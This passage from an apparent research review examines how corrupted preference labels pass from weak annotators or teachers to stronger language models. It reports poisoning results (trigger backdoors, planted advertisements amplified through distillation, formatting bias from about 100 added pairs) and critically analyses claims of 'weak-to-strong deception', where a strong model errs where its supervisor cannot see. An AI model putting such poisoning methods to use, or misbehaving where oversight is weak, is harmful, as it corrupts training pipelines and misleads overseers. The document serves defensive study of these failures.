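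$$n_{\text{RLHF}} \le \frac{\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2}{0.28}, \qquad n_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\lambda\,\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\|^2}{0.28}$$

Here $\omega^\dagger$ stands for reward weights that make the target the best policy, $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_\mu$ are the parameters of the target and the reference model, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Under DPO, doubling the target's distance from the reference quadruples the number of poisoned pairs needed. The paper concludes that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as this distance grows.

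That conclusion depends on the setting. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the relation between reward and policy that underlies DPO gives $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu)$. Without clean data, both numbers then grow with the square of the same distance and differ only by a constant factor of $\beta^2$. With clean data, the guaranteed minimum for DPO drops by one for every clean pair, so a large dataset can leave no guarantee.

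The analysis also assumes that RLHF finds the best policy for the learned reward. Under this assumption, any error in the reward model reaches the policy in full, so the theory can't show whether real policy training filters out errors.

### Judges that score the trained model's own answers

Baumgärtner and colleagues used a judge smaller than the model it trained, as in the weak-to-strong pipeline: FLAN-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters, judged for FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion. They planted pairs in the judge's training data that favoured replies mentioning a company, group or organisation in a positive or negative light. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the planted pairs equalled 4.6% of the original number of pairs. After training on them, the judge preferred a planted reply to the one people had chosen in 88% of comparisons, up from 22%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at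 about 72%.

The researchers trained the larger model by having it write 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuning it on the answer the judge scored highest. One round at least doubled the frequency of the planted mentions in most of their experiments, and further rounds usually raised it again. These increases are relative to the larger model before that round, so they do not show that the error became greater than the judge's. The larger model had also seen planted replies directly in its first fine-tuning data, and the attack weakened when the researchers gave the two models separate data.

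Even less corrupted data is enough to give a reward model a stylistic bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair containing lists or bold text from a dataset based on UltraFeedback, which left about 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted reply won and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models. The two replies in each test pair were identical except for formatting, so an unbiased reward model would choose the formatted one half the time.

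| Added share | Chose the list | Chose the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The second row corresponds to about 100 added pairs. With 200 test pairs per format, each figure has a margin of error of several points, but the jump for lists is much larger. As with answer length, there is no clear difference in quality to counteract the planted preference.

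Zhang and colleagues then used these judges to label answers written by Llama-3-8B and trained that model on the labels with DPO. Afterwards, the model used lists and bold text more often. This happened even with the judge that had seen no added pairs, so the planted preference explains only part of the increase. They point out that changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content, and a model that writes its own answers can exploit this. A fixed pool of answers limits the effect, because a strong model trained on it can learn only from the format differences already present in the pairs.

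### Bias that grows from teacher to student

The comparison is most direct when one model trains on text written by another, because researchers can count the same behaviour in both. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted biased answers in a teacher model's training data, then trained a student model on the teacher's text. In the main experiments, the bias was an advertisement for an invented company. The table shows how often each model's answers contained the planted content.

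| Bias and test | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, one targeted task | Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-2B | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Advertisement, one targeted task | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| Advertisement, one targeted task | Qwen2-14B, Qwen2-7B | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| Meat dishes in recipe summaries | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Advertisement, tasks neither model trained on | Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-2B | 5.6% | 33.4% |

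The advertisement appeared in only 25 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples in the targeted attack, and in 50 in the attack on many tasks. The increase in the first row is uncertain because results varied by 7 to 10 points across three runs. But the student's rate was higher than the teacher's in every pairing, and the rise on unfamiliar tasks is much larger than the variation between runs.

The numbers of training examples help explain the growth on unfamiliar tasks. In the attack on many tasks, 0.5% of the teacher's training data contained the advertisement. The teacher added it to about 69% of its answers on the student's tasks, so roughly 3,450 of the student's 5,000 training texts contained it. The teacher had learned to leave the advertisement out on other tasks from thousands of ordinary answers. The student saw far fewer clean answers and learned to advertise almost everywhere.

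These students were smaller than their teachers, the reverse of the weak-to-strong order. A written answer also carries much more information than a label saying which of two replies is better. Giving the student the teacher's word probabilities as well as the text raised the rate of planted content by up to another 4 points.

### Passing on changes in probability instead of labels

Zhu and colleagues align a strong model without any labels from the weak one. Their method, WSPO, compares the weak model before and after its own preference training and trains the strong model to change in the same direction. Given a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), the loss is

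$$\ell_{\text{WSPO}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi^{\text{strong}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The second logarithm is the weak model's implicit reward without the factor β. The loss reaches zero when the strong model's change in log-probability equals the weak model's change divided by γ. At γ = 1 this target equals the weak model's change, and at γ = 0.1, the value in the HH-RLHF experiment, it is ten times as large. If preference training made a reply 1.2 times as likely in the weak model, the target for the strong model is to make it $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, times as likely. The formula enlarges harmful changes by the same factor as useful ones, though training may stop well short of the target.

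Zhu and colleagues report that alignment increases when it is transferred from the weak model to the strong one. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Both models are from the Qwen2 family, and the weak one has 1.5 billion parameters while the strong one has 7 billion.

| Version | Weak model, before and after DPO | Strong model, before and after WSPO | Odds of winning, weak | Odds of winning, strong |
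|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 2.4 → 4.0 | 39.7 → 49.6 | × 1.7 | × 1.5 |
| Base model, fine-tuned | 0.9 → 2.6 | 5.3 → 29.0 | × 2.9 | × 7.3 |

A gain of 1.6 points when scores are near zero is hard to compare with a gain of 9.9 points when they are near 50. Measured in odds, the instruction-tuned strong model improved slightly less than the weak model paired with it, while the other strong model improved much more. The instruction-tuned strong model scored 39.3 with ordinary DPO, so WSPO did transfer something useful.

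An even smaller weak model, with half a billion parameters, gained nothing from its own preference training, but the resulting change in its probabilities still raised the strong model's score to 45.0. Checking a weak model's answers might therefore miss a harmful change that becomes visible only in the strong model. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, since they used no poisoned weak model. They also did not consider safety when designing the loss, and they did not explain the amplification.

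### Preferences in scores on unrelated text

A poisoned annotator might also pass on its preference while labelling pairs that have nothing to do with it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an extreme version of this. A student model with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, prompted or further trained to favour one animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The student then learned with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compared eight attempts at each prompt and reinforced those with above-average scores. For every run, the researchers trained a second student under a judge that favoured a different animal, then measured how far apart the two students' preferences had moved.

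The students moved detectably towards their judges' animals in 18 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7% between the twins. The animals that students named in sampled answers shifted in only two combinations, by less than a percentage point, and chance could explain that given the number of tests.

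To first order, one training step changes the student's preference $B$ for one animal over the other by

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

where η is the step size and $A(c_i)$ is the judge's score for text $c_i$ relative to the other attempts. The last factor, $k(c_i)$, measures how far the preference moves when the student becomes more likely to write that text. The judge's liking for an animal must therefore alter its scores, and it must raise them on texts that push the student towards that animal. The effect then has to build up over 80 steps and reach the student's answers.

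Asking a judge what it prefers does not show how much of that preference its scores will pass on to the student. Judges that favoured an animal gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with its name. Kim and Choi also trained judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which animal won. These judges held the preference reliably on new comparisons, but its effect on their scores for the student's lists was only a quarter to two fifths as large. In three combinations, the student no longer moved towards the favoured animal.

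The effect also seems to need closely matched models. Judges from another model family produced no established transfer in any of the 46 combinations, and judges with 8 billion parameters produced none in 16. These judges' scores reflected their preferences but favoured different texts, which did not push the student in the right direction. In 12 further tests, with judges prompted to value rude, harsh or persuasive answers, six students had moved detectably by the end of training, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it.

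An annotator much smaller than the strong model is not a close match for it, and Kim and Choi did not test a small annotator with a larger student. In the weak-to-strong pipeline, this hidden route probably matters much less than the open one, in which the annotator labels harmful requests directly.

### When the hand-over shrinks an error and when it enlarges it

Choosing between two replies makes an annotator's learned preferences more extreme. Consider a category that the annotator recognises and where one reply is always clearly better. With unlimited human labels to train on, the annotator would make no errors in that category if 40% of the human labels were wrong, but would get every pair wrong if 60% were.

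The sharpening is weaker when there are few examples. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, every label on a triggered prompt was false, but with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the reward model chose the harmful reply on only 57.5% of triggered test pairs.

Corrupting a tiny share of the data was enough when the clean data had no examples that contradicted the corrupted ones. All the prompts with triggers had reversed labels, the format study had removed all other formatted pairs, and the planted advertisements were in tasks missing from the teacher's clean data. Attacks without a trigger were contradicted by clean examples and needed to corrupt a quarter to half of the data.

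Training must also include enough affected examples for the error to carry over. The policy in the PPO experiment was trained on few prompts containing the trigger, while planted answers made up most of the student's training text in the distillation experiment. In the weak-to-strong pipeline, the developer controls the number of affected examples through the pool's size, and a larger pool repeats the annotator's wrong preferences more often.

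| Study | Judge or teacher → trained model | Corrupted share | Error in the judge or teacher | Error in the trained model | Main difference from the weak-to-strong pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afzali and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | 5% → 20% | More labels contradict people | Harmlessness GRA falls by 4.2 (CW-DPO) or 7.9 (WS-DPO) | None |
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama-2 7B → Llama-2 7B and 13B | 4% | Accuracy with trigger falls from 73.3 to 30.4 | No backdoor | Trigger; model writes its own answers |
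| Rando and Tramèr | Same | 5% | Accuracy with trigger falls to 28.2 | Backdoor emerges | Same |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | No judge → Llama-2 7B | 5%, random | – | Harm score rises by 4.26 with the trigger | Trigger; DPO on the poisoned labels |
| *PoisonBench* | No judge → 21 models | 3% | – | Planted mentions rise by 0.7 to 81.9 points | Trigger; DPO on the poisoned labels |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XL → FLAN-T5 XXL | 4.6% | Choice of planted reply rises from 22% to 88% | Planted mentions double in most experiments | Model writes its own answers and sees planted text |
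| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B → Llama-3-8B | 1.4%, lists | Choice of list rises from 51% to 79.5% | More formatting, but also with the unpoisoned judge | Same size; model writes its own answers |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Gemma2-9B → Gemma2-2B | 0.25%, one task | 69.4% of answers | 76.9% of answers | Larger to smaller; text |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Same | 0.5%, unfamiliar tasks | 5.6% of answers | 33.4% of answers | Same |
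| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B → Qwen2-7B | None | No planted error; win rate rises from 2.4 to 4.0 | No planted error; win rate rises from 39.7 to 49.6 | Changes in probability instead of labels |
| Kim and Choi | Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B → same model | No false labels; judge favours an animal | Preference built in by prompt or training | Small shift in 18 of 46 combinations | Unrelated text; matched models |

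## Failures that occur without corrupted labels

A strong model can fail even when every human label is correct, and the result can look like poisoning. Inherited bias, an error that passes from faulty human labels through the annotator to the strong model, should leave two signs. The annotator already makes the error on pairs in the pool before the strong model trains, and retraining the annotator on trusted labels removes it. Other failures arise when the annotator judges unfamiliar responses, when the model is applied to a different preference dataset, when the annotator's labels had low confidence, or when training also optimizes a second objective.

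### Labelling the strong model's own responses

In the main pipeline, the pool of responses is fixed before training starts. In online DPO, the strong model writes two responses to each prompt during training, a judge picks the better one, and the model learns from that pair before writing more. Afzali and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B as the strong model. The judge was either their weak annotator (a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B) or a reward model trained by other developers. The table gives the strong model's GRA.

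| Judge and method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated reward model, ordinary DPO | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Weak annotator, CW-DPO | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Weak annotator, WS-DPO | 56.3 | 44.1 |

Nobody had tampered with the human labels, but with the weak annotator as judge, training on HH-RLHF achieved little and training on TL;DR did harm, with the GRA falling below 50.

Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the responses the annotator trained on and those it had to judge. The annotator learned from pairs in an existing dataset, and the usual pool of responses comes from the same dataset, so it resembles those pairs. The strong model's responses are different and keep changing during training. When Afzali and colleagues converted responses into vectors with BERT, an older language model, and plotted them, the strong model's responses fell in a different region from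 both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dataset.

The plot shows that the text was unfamiliar, but not how often the annotator misjudged it, and the paper doesn't report the annotator's accuracy on the new responses. Other causes are plausible too. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are probably closer in quality than two responses from a dataset, so even a good annotator would make more mistakes. A model that trains on its own answers can also drift towards whatever the annotator overrates, as happened with lists and bold text in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. This drift would explain the TL;DR result better than unfamiliarity alone, because random judgments should leave the model roughly where it started.

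Confidence weighting did not consistently improve the online version. CW-DPO scored 1.2 points lower than WS-DPO on HH-RLHF and 2.1 points higher on TL;DR. If the annotator had been unsure about the pairs it misjudged, the weighting should have given CW-DPO a clearer lead.

The 30-point gap on HH-RLHF probably overstates the effect of the mismatch, because the two judges were also trained differently. The dedicated judge was Hugging Face's *Qwen2-0.5B-Reward*, a public model about the same size as the annotator. Its model card reports 72.8% accuracy on its own evaluation set and lists the training data as unknown. The annotator matches about 63% of human labels on HH-RLHF. These figures come from different test data, so they can't be compared directly, but the dedicated model may be a better judge of responses in general. It may also have been trained on text more like the strong model's.

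A better comparison keeps the annotator the same and changes only the source of the pairs. Afzali and colleagues do this for CW-DPO, but their offline figures, 61.3 on HH-RLHF and 56.6 on TL;DR, do not match the 73.3 and 62.7 they reported earlier for Qwen2.5-3B. The lower figures are identical to their results for OPT-13B, so Afzali and colleagues may have copied the wrong row. With the earlier values, moving from offline to online pairs lowers the scores by 18.2 and 16.5 points instead of 6.2 and 10.4, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch than the paper's own comparison provides.

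Reusing one annotator to label newly generated pairs seems safe only while the new responses resemble the ones that people labelled.

A developer could tell this failure from inherited bias by asking people to label some of the strong model's new responses and some pairs from the original pool, using the same prompts for both. If the new responses are the problem, the annotator will agree with people at its usual rate on the original pairs and less often on the new responses, probably across many subjects. An annotator trained on poisoned labels would already disagree with people on the original pairs, mainly in the poisoned category.

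### Moving to a different preference dataset

An annotator and a strong model can both do well on data like their own training set and poorly on other data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* measures this within two broad goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness datasets are HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The harmlessness datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and RAIL, which rates answers on several responsible-AI criteria.

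The researchers trained a small reward model (the teacher) on the original labels for half of one dataset, then used it to label the other half. They trained a larger reward model (the student) on those labels. Without further training, they tested both models on pairs from the same dataset and from the other two datasets with the same goal. The teacher and student were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, or Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. The students only score responses, so the results are about judging responses rather than writing them.

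The table gives the percentage of test labels that each model matched. The last column is for a large model of the same kind trained on the original labels instead of the teacher's.

| Models | Training data | Test data | Teacher | Student | Large model, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF, helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.0 |
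| Llama | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF, helpful | 62.1 | 62.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | 70.0 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| Llama | HH-RLHF, harmless | RAIL | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF, helpful | 59.4 | 59.4 | 58.4 |

The Llama student trained on harmlessness labels from HH-RLHF beat its teacher by three points on that data but showed no gain over it on RAIL. In another test, the researchers added Burns and colleagues' confidence term to the loss. A Qwen student trained this way on PKU-SafeRLHF beat its teacher by 1.2 points on that dataset but scored 0.4 points below it on HH-RLHF.

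Such cases are exceptions, though. Students trained in the ordinary way beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 moves from one dataset to another. The low accuracy after some moves is more worrying. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher, but it matched only 54.4% of helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF, compared with 53.0% for the teacher and 50% for guessing.

The paper reports three measures. The first is the student's gain over its teacher on the dataset they trained on, and the second is its gain on a new dataset. The third, the net transfer score, is the gain on the new dataset minus any amount by which the student fell below its teacher on the original one, so it penalizes a student that improves on new data at the expense of the original. For example, SEAM is a method in which the strong model writes reasons to help the weak one label. With the Llama models, a student trained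 this way on HelpSteer3 gained 10.0 points on HH-RLHF but lost 15.7 on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.7.

To see how much of the loss comes from the teacher's labels, let $A_T$ be the accuracy on dataset $T$ of a large model trained on $T$'s original labels. Let $A_S^{\text{orig}}$ and $A_S^{\text{weak}}$ be the accuracies, also on $T$, of large models trained on another dataset $S$ with the original labels and with the teacher's labels. Then

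$$A_T - A_S^{\text{weak}} = \big(A_T - A_S^{\text{orig}}\big) + \big(A_S^{\text{orig}} - A_S^{\text{weak}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the shortfall from changing datasets, and the second is the additional shortfall from learning from a weak teacher. On average over the 24 moves, the brackets are 5.22 and 1.15 points, so more than four fifths of the shortfall would remain even with the original labels. The proportions vary a good deal. When the Llama models move from HelpSteer3 to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the brackets are 11.7 and 6.6 points, so the weak labels account for over a third of the shortfall.

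The average also combines two quite different groups. By the paper's figures, changing datasets lowers accuracy by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. Sometimes changing datasets raises accuracy. Llama matched 96.5% of PKU-SafeRLHF's test labels after training on RAIL's original labels, but only 89.3% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF's own.

It isn't clear why the datasets differ so much. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The labeling also differed. Crowdworkers chose between two replies for HH-RLHF, several people graded each comparison for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. Some of the apparent errors may therefore reflect differences in what the judges valued. The researchers do not try to separate these causes.

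### Keeping the student's representations near their starting point

The same researchers propose a remedy based on the idea that a pretrained model already has features useful for judging many kinds of response, and that training on one dataset pulls it away from them. Their method, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student when its internal activations move far from the copy's. For one prompt and response, the penalty is

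$$D = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|H_t^{\text{student}} - H_t^{\text{frozen}}\big\|^2$$

Here $H_t$ is the vector of activations at the last layer for token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $d$ is the length of each vector. Training adds the penalties for both responses, multiplied by a small factor λ, to the usual loss. This makes training take about 14% longer, and the frozen copy is unnecessary afterward.

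For Llama models moving from UltraFeedback to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, anchoring raised the student's gain over its teacher from 0.6 to 4.4 points. Averaged over all the moves between datasets, it reduced the extra performance loss from weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23 points. This comparison may overstate the benefit, because the models trained on original labels had no anchoring. If anchoring helps with any kind of label, part of the reduction is unrelated to weak supervision.

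Simpler ways of restraining the student gave mixed results. For Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early and training fewer parameters both helped less than anchoring. Penalizing changes in the model's parameters gave a larger gain than anchoring on UltraFeedback (9.0 points against 7.9) but a smaller one on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.2 against 8.2). The researchers tried λ at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The smallest value was generally best, so an even weaker setting could work better.

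Anchoring also failed when the Qwen models moved from HelpSteer3 to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The anchored student matched 56.8% of labels, 2.6 points below both its teacher and the ordinary student. The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also did worse than the small teacher, so errors in the teacher's labels can't be the main reason for the low score.

A developer who suspects inherited bias can use this control. If a strong model trained on trusted labels from the original dataset also fails on the new dataset, the dataset change caused the failure. If only the model trained on the annotator's labels fails, those labels are the likely cause, and the developer would then check whether the annotator was trained on corrupted human labels or was too weak.

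### Confident errors where the annotator is unsure

A strong model can also be confidently wrong about pairs on which the weak model was undecided. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* calls these cases blind spots. The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the weak model and an 8-billion-parameter one as the strong model, and took 15,000 pairs each from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They trained the weak model on a third of each set, used it to label another third for training the strong model, and kept the last third, with human labels, for testing.

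A model's confidence is based on the average log-probability per token that it gives to each response. The average for the response people rejected is subtracted from the average for the one they preferred, and the sigmoid function converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Values above 0.5 mean that the model favours the preferred response. An error counts as a blind-spot error if the strong model's confidence is below 0.25 while the weak model's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The score is the share of all the strong model's errors that are blind-spot errors.

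A broader score also includes errors on which the weak model was confidently wrong, so subtracting the narrower score from it leaves the confident errors that the models share. The weak model in these experiments learned either by imitating preferred responses (SFT) or by RLHF. The strong model learned either by imitating the weak model's choices or by reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward model fitted to those choices. The percentages are shares of the strong model's errors.

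| Dataset | Weak → strong training | Blind-spot errors | Errors where both were confidently wrong | Variance of strong model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.014 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RL | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.016 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.014 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RL | 45.7% | 2.9% | 0.088 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 2.3% | 11.5% | 0.025 |
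| HH-RLHF | SFT → RL | 16.2% | 7.6% | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 4.0% | 9.2% | 0.025 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RL | 7.3% | 22.7% | 0.050 |

In the RLHF → RL row for PKU-SafeRLHF, nearly all of the strong model's confident errors fell where the weak model was unsure. In the row for HH-RLHF, the weak model was also confidently wrong on three quarters of the strong model's confident errors, as we would expect if the strong model had inherited them.

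The last column gives the variance of the strong model's confidence. Across the eight settings, this variance has a rank correlation of 0.929 with the blind-spot score, or 0.893 without the extreme case on PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers suggest high variance as an early warning of such failures, but call the result exploratory because it rests on so few settings. They did not test whether reducing the variance would reduce the errors.

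Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. A model whose confidence always stays near 0.5 has low variance and can't make a blind-spot error, which requires confidence below 0.25. But variance doesn't fully explain these errors, because on HH-RLHF the SFT → RL model had lower variance than the RLHF → RL model and more than twice the share of blind-spot errors.

A larger problem is that the strong models were wrong on 47 to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, about the rate expected from guessing. By this measure, they had learned almost nothing about which response people preferred. The test therefore shows more about where a nearly random judge is confident than about how a competent strong model would fail. Also, none of the strong models was trained with DPO.

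Even so, comparing the two models pair by pair can help diagnose an error. On test pairs with trusted labels, a developer can check whether the annotator was confidently wrong, as inherited bias would suggest, or just unsure. This check can mislead. Two models from one family may share an error because of their pretraining, which could look like inherited bias. And if an attacker reverses about half of the labels in a category, the annotator becomes unsure there, which would look like an ordinary blind spot. Retraining the annotator on trusted labels for that category would show whether the original labels had caused the uncertainty.

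### Conflicting goals and "weak-to-strong deception"

Blind spots are more worrying if a strong model makes its errors there to escape notice. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) raised this possibility in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. They used a weak model's labels to train strong models to be harmless while adding a conflicting goal, then checked which correct judgments the strong models lost.

Their early experiments used reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, with up to 6.7 billion parameters. In each pair, one response was less harmful according to the dataset's labels. The weak model learned from 4,000 such labels and labelled another 4,000 pairs for the strong model, and the rest of the data served as a test. There were three versions of the strong model's training:

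- With no conflict, it learned only from the weak model's harmlessness labels.
- With explicit conflict, the loss also rewarded it for preferring the harmful response whenever it already leaned that way.
- With implicit conflict, it also learned from 4,000 correct helpfulness labels.

Yang and colleagues then looked at the test pairs that the strong model got right without the conflict and wrong with it. They call these losses the conflict tax. To divide up the losses, they say that a model "knows" a pair if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right response a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is

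$$\text{DS} = \frac{\text{lost pairs that the strong model knows and the weak model does not}}{\text{all lost pairs}}$$

In the reward-model experiments, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. Scores rose as the strong model became more capable or the weak model less capable. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO and with SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model. The pattern also held in later tests on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

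They suggest that a strong model can sense what its supervisor knows and prefers to misbehave elsewhere. The losses may have a simpler cause, which is easiest to see in the explicit version. Let $q$ be the probability that the weak model gives the correct response, which serves as the training label, and let $M$ be the strong model's probability for the same response. While $M$ is below 0.5, the loss for that pair is

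$$-q\log M - (1-q)\log(1-M) - \alpha\log(1-M)$$

This is lowest at $M = q/(1+\alpha)$. With α at 0.5, the value in the main experiments, that point is below 0.5 exactly when $q$ is below 0.75. If the strong model starts out leaning slightly the wrong way and $q = 0.9$, training pushes $M$ past 0.5, the extra term switches off, and $M$ settles at 0.9. With the same start and $q = 0.6$, $M$ settles at 0.4 and the model stays wrong. The cut-off for what the weak model "knows" is also 0.75. If the strong model fitted each pair separately, this loss would therefore create lasting errors only on pairs the weak model does not know, regardless of what the strong model had learned about its supervisor.

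A similar explanation could apply to the implicit version. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4, and a label of 0.9 to about 2.2. If learning about helpfulness lowered every gap by 1, only the first preference would reverse. SimPO and DPO use only the weak model's choices, not its probabilities. But its choices are less consistent on unfamiliar pairs, so the preferences the strong model learns from those pairs should also be weaker and easier to reverse.

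The deception score's growth with the capability gap is harder to interpret. A more capable strong model knows more pairs that its supervisor does not, so more of its losses can fall among those pairs. Yang and colleagues checked for this with their largest GPT-2 model as supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of such pairs in the test set. However, a model can lose only pairs that it would otherwise get right, and for a more capable model these include more pairs that the supervisor does not know. A better baseline would be the share of such pairs among all those the model would otherwise get right.

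Yang and colleagues trained the strong model only on labels that were correct and that the weak model had given with high confidence, but the deception scores did not fall. They suggest that the strong model might infer its supervisor's limits from which subjects are missing. Alternatively, without labels on those subjects, there may have been nothing to stop the second goal from changing the model's preferences. The scores fell somewhat when the weak model trained a mid-sized one, which then trained the strong model. Either explanation would lead us to expect this, because the mid-sized model can label more of the pairs correctly, so neither result shows which explanation is right.

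"Deception" normally means leading someone to believe something false, usually on purpose. The supervisor in these experiments labels the data once and never sees the strong model's answers, so the strong model gains nothing by hiding its errors. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a second goal overrides harmlessness mostly where the weak model gave little guidance. Strong models trained on weak labels showed a similar pattern in tests without a conflict between goals, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weak model's wrong labels could explain it. The researchers who introduced the blind-spot measure also use the word "deception", but state that their score does not prove strategic intent.

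An experimenter could directly test whether the strong model's errors come from the labels' uncertainty or from the supervisor's lack of knowledge by making correct labels uncertain on randomly chosen pairs, in the same proportions as a real supervisor's labels. If the errors moved to those pairs, uncertain labels would be enough to explain them. Better evidence of deception would be a strong model that changed its answers to the same prompts depending on which supervisor was going to check them.

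Yang and colleagues' version without a conflict also provides the comparison needed to identify inherited bias. An error that the strong model learned from its annotator should appear with or without the second goal, while an error caused by the conflict should appear only with it. The comparison works only if the second goal is first introduced during the strong model's training. If the human-labelled set already mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, as in the skewed mixtures of HH-RLHF, the annotator's labels reflect a compromise between the two, and removing the second goal later will not undo it.

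## Ways to limit the damage

A developer who suspects that some human labels are wrong can keep them and change the loss so that training allows for some mistakes. Other defences are to remove suspicious pairs, combine labels from several annotators, or pay trusted people for new labels. Apart from confidence weighting, nobody seems to have tested any of these on poisoned human labels that pass through a weak annotator to a strong model. The evidence comes from simpler settings, so applying it to this pipeline is partly inference.

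### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

rDPO (robust DPO), a 2024 method, assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being reversed, whatever the pair is about. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives the formula for rDPO and tests it against newer methods.

The correction follows from a short calculation. Let $m$ be the model's margin in favour of the better response, and let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss when the label is correct. A reversed label gives the loss $\ell(-m)$ instead. The aim is a corrected loss, $a$ times the loss on the observed label minus $b$ times the loss on the opposite label, that equals $\ell(m)$ on average. Since the label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the average is

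$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a - \varepsilon b\big]\,\ell(m) + \big[\varepsilon a - (1-\varepsilon)b\big]\,\ell(-m)$$

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0, which gives

$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad b = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At an error rate of 0.1, the coefficients are 1.125 and 0.125. At 0.35, they are 2.17 and 1.17. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the corrected loss equals the ordinary DPO loss minus $bm$, where $b$ is the smaller coefficient and $m$ is the margin in favour of the labelled response. The extra term therefore pushes the model toward the labelled response with constant strength $b$, whether the label is right or wrong.

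The extra push makes training noisier. At the start of ordinary DPO, each label pushes with a strength of 0.5. Under rDPO the strength is 0.63 at an error rate of 0.1 and 1.67 at 0.35. The average push is still 0.5, as it would be with clean labels, because the wrong labels cancel part of the push from the correct ones. The correction therefore removes the bias that wrong labels cause, but it cannot restore the information they lose. The variance of the individual pushes is 18 times as large at 0.35 as at 0.1, so the model needs far more labels to average it out.

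A developer could use the same correction when training the annotator, whose Bradley–Terry loss has the same form. In the earlier example, a reversal rate of 20% lowered the annotator's confidence weight on a pair from 0.80 to 0.48. With enough labels, the correction would bring the weight back to 0.80 without changing which response the annotator prefers.

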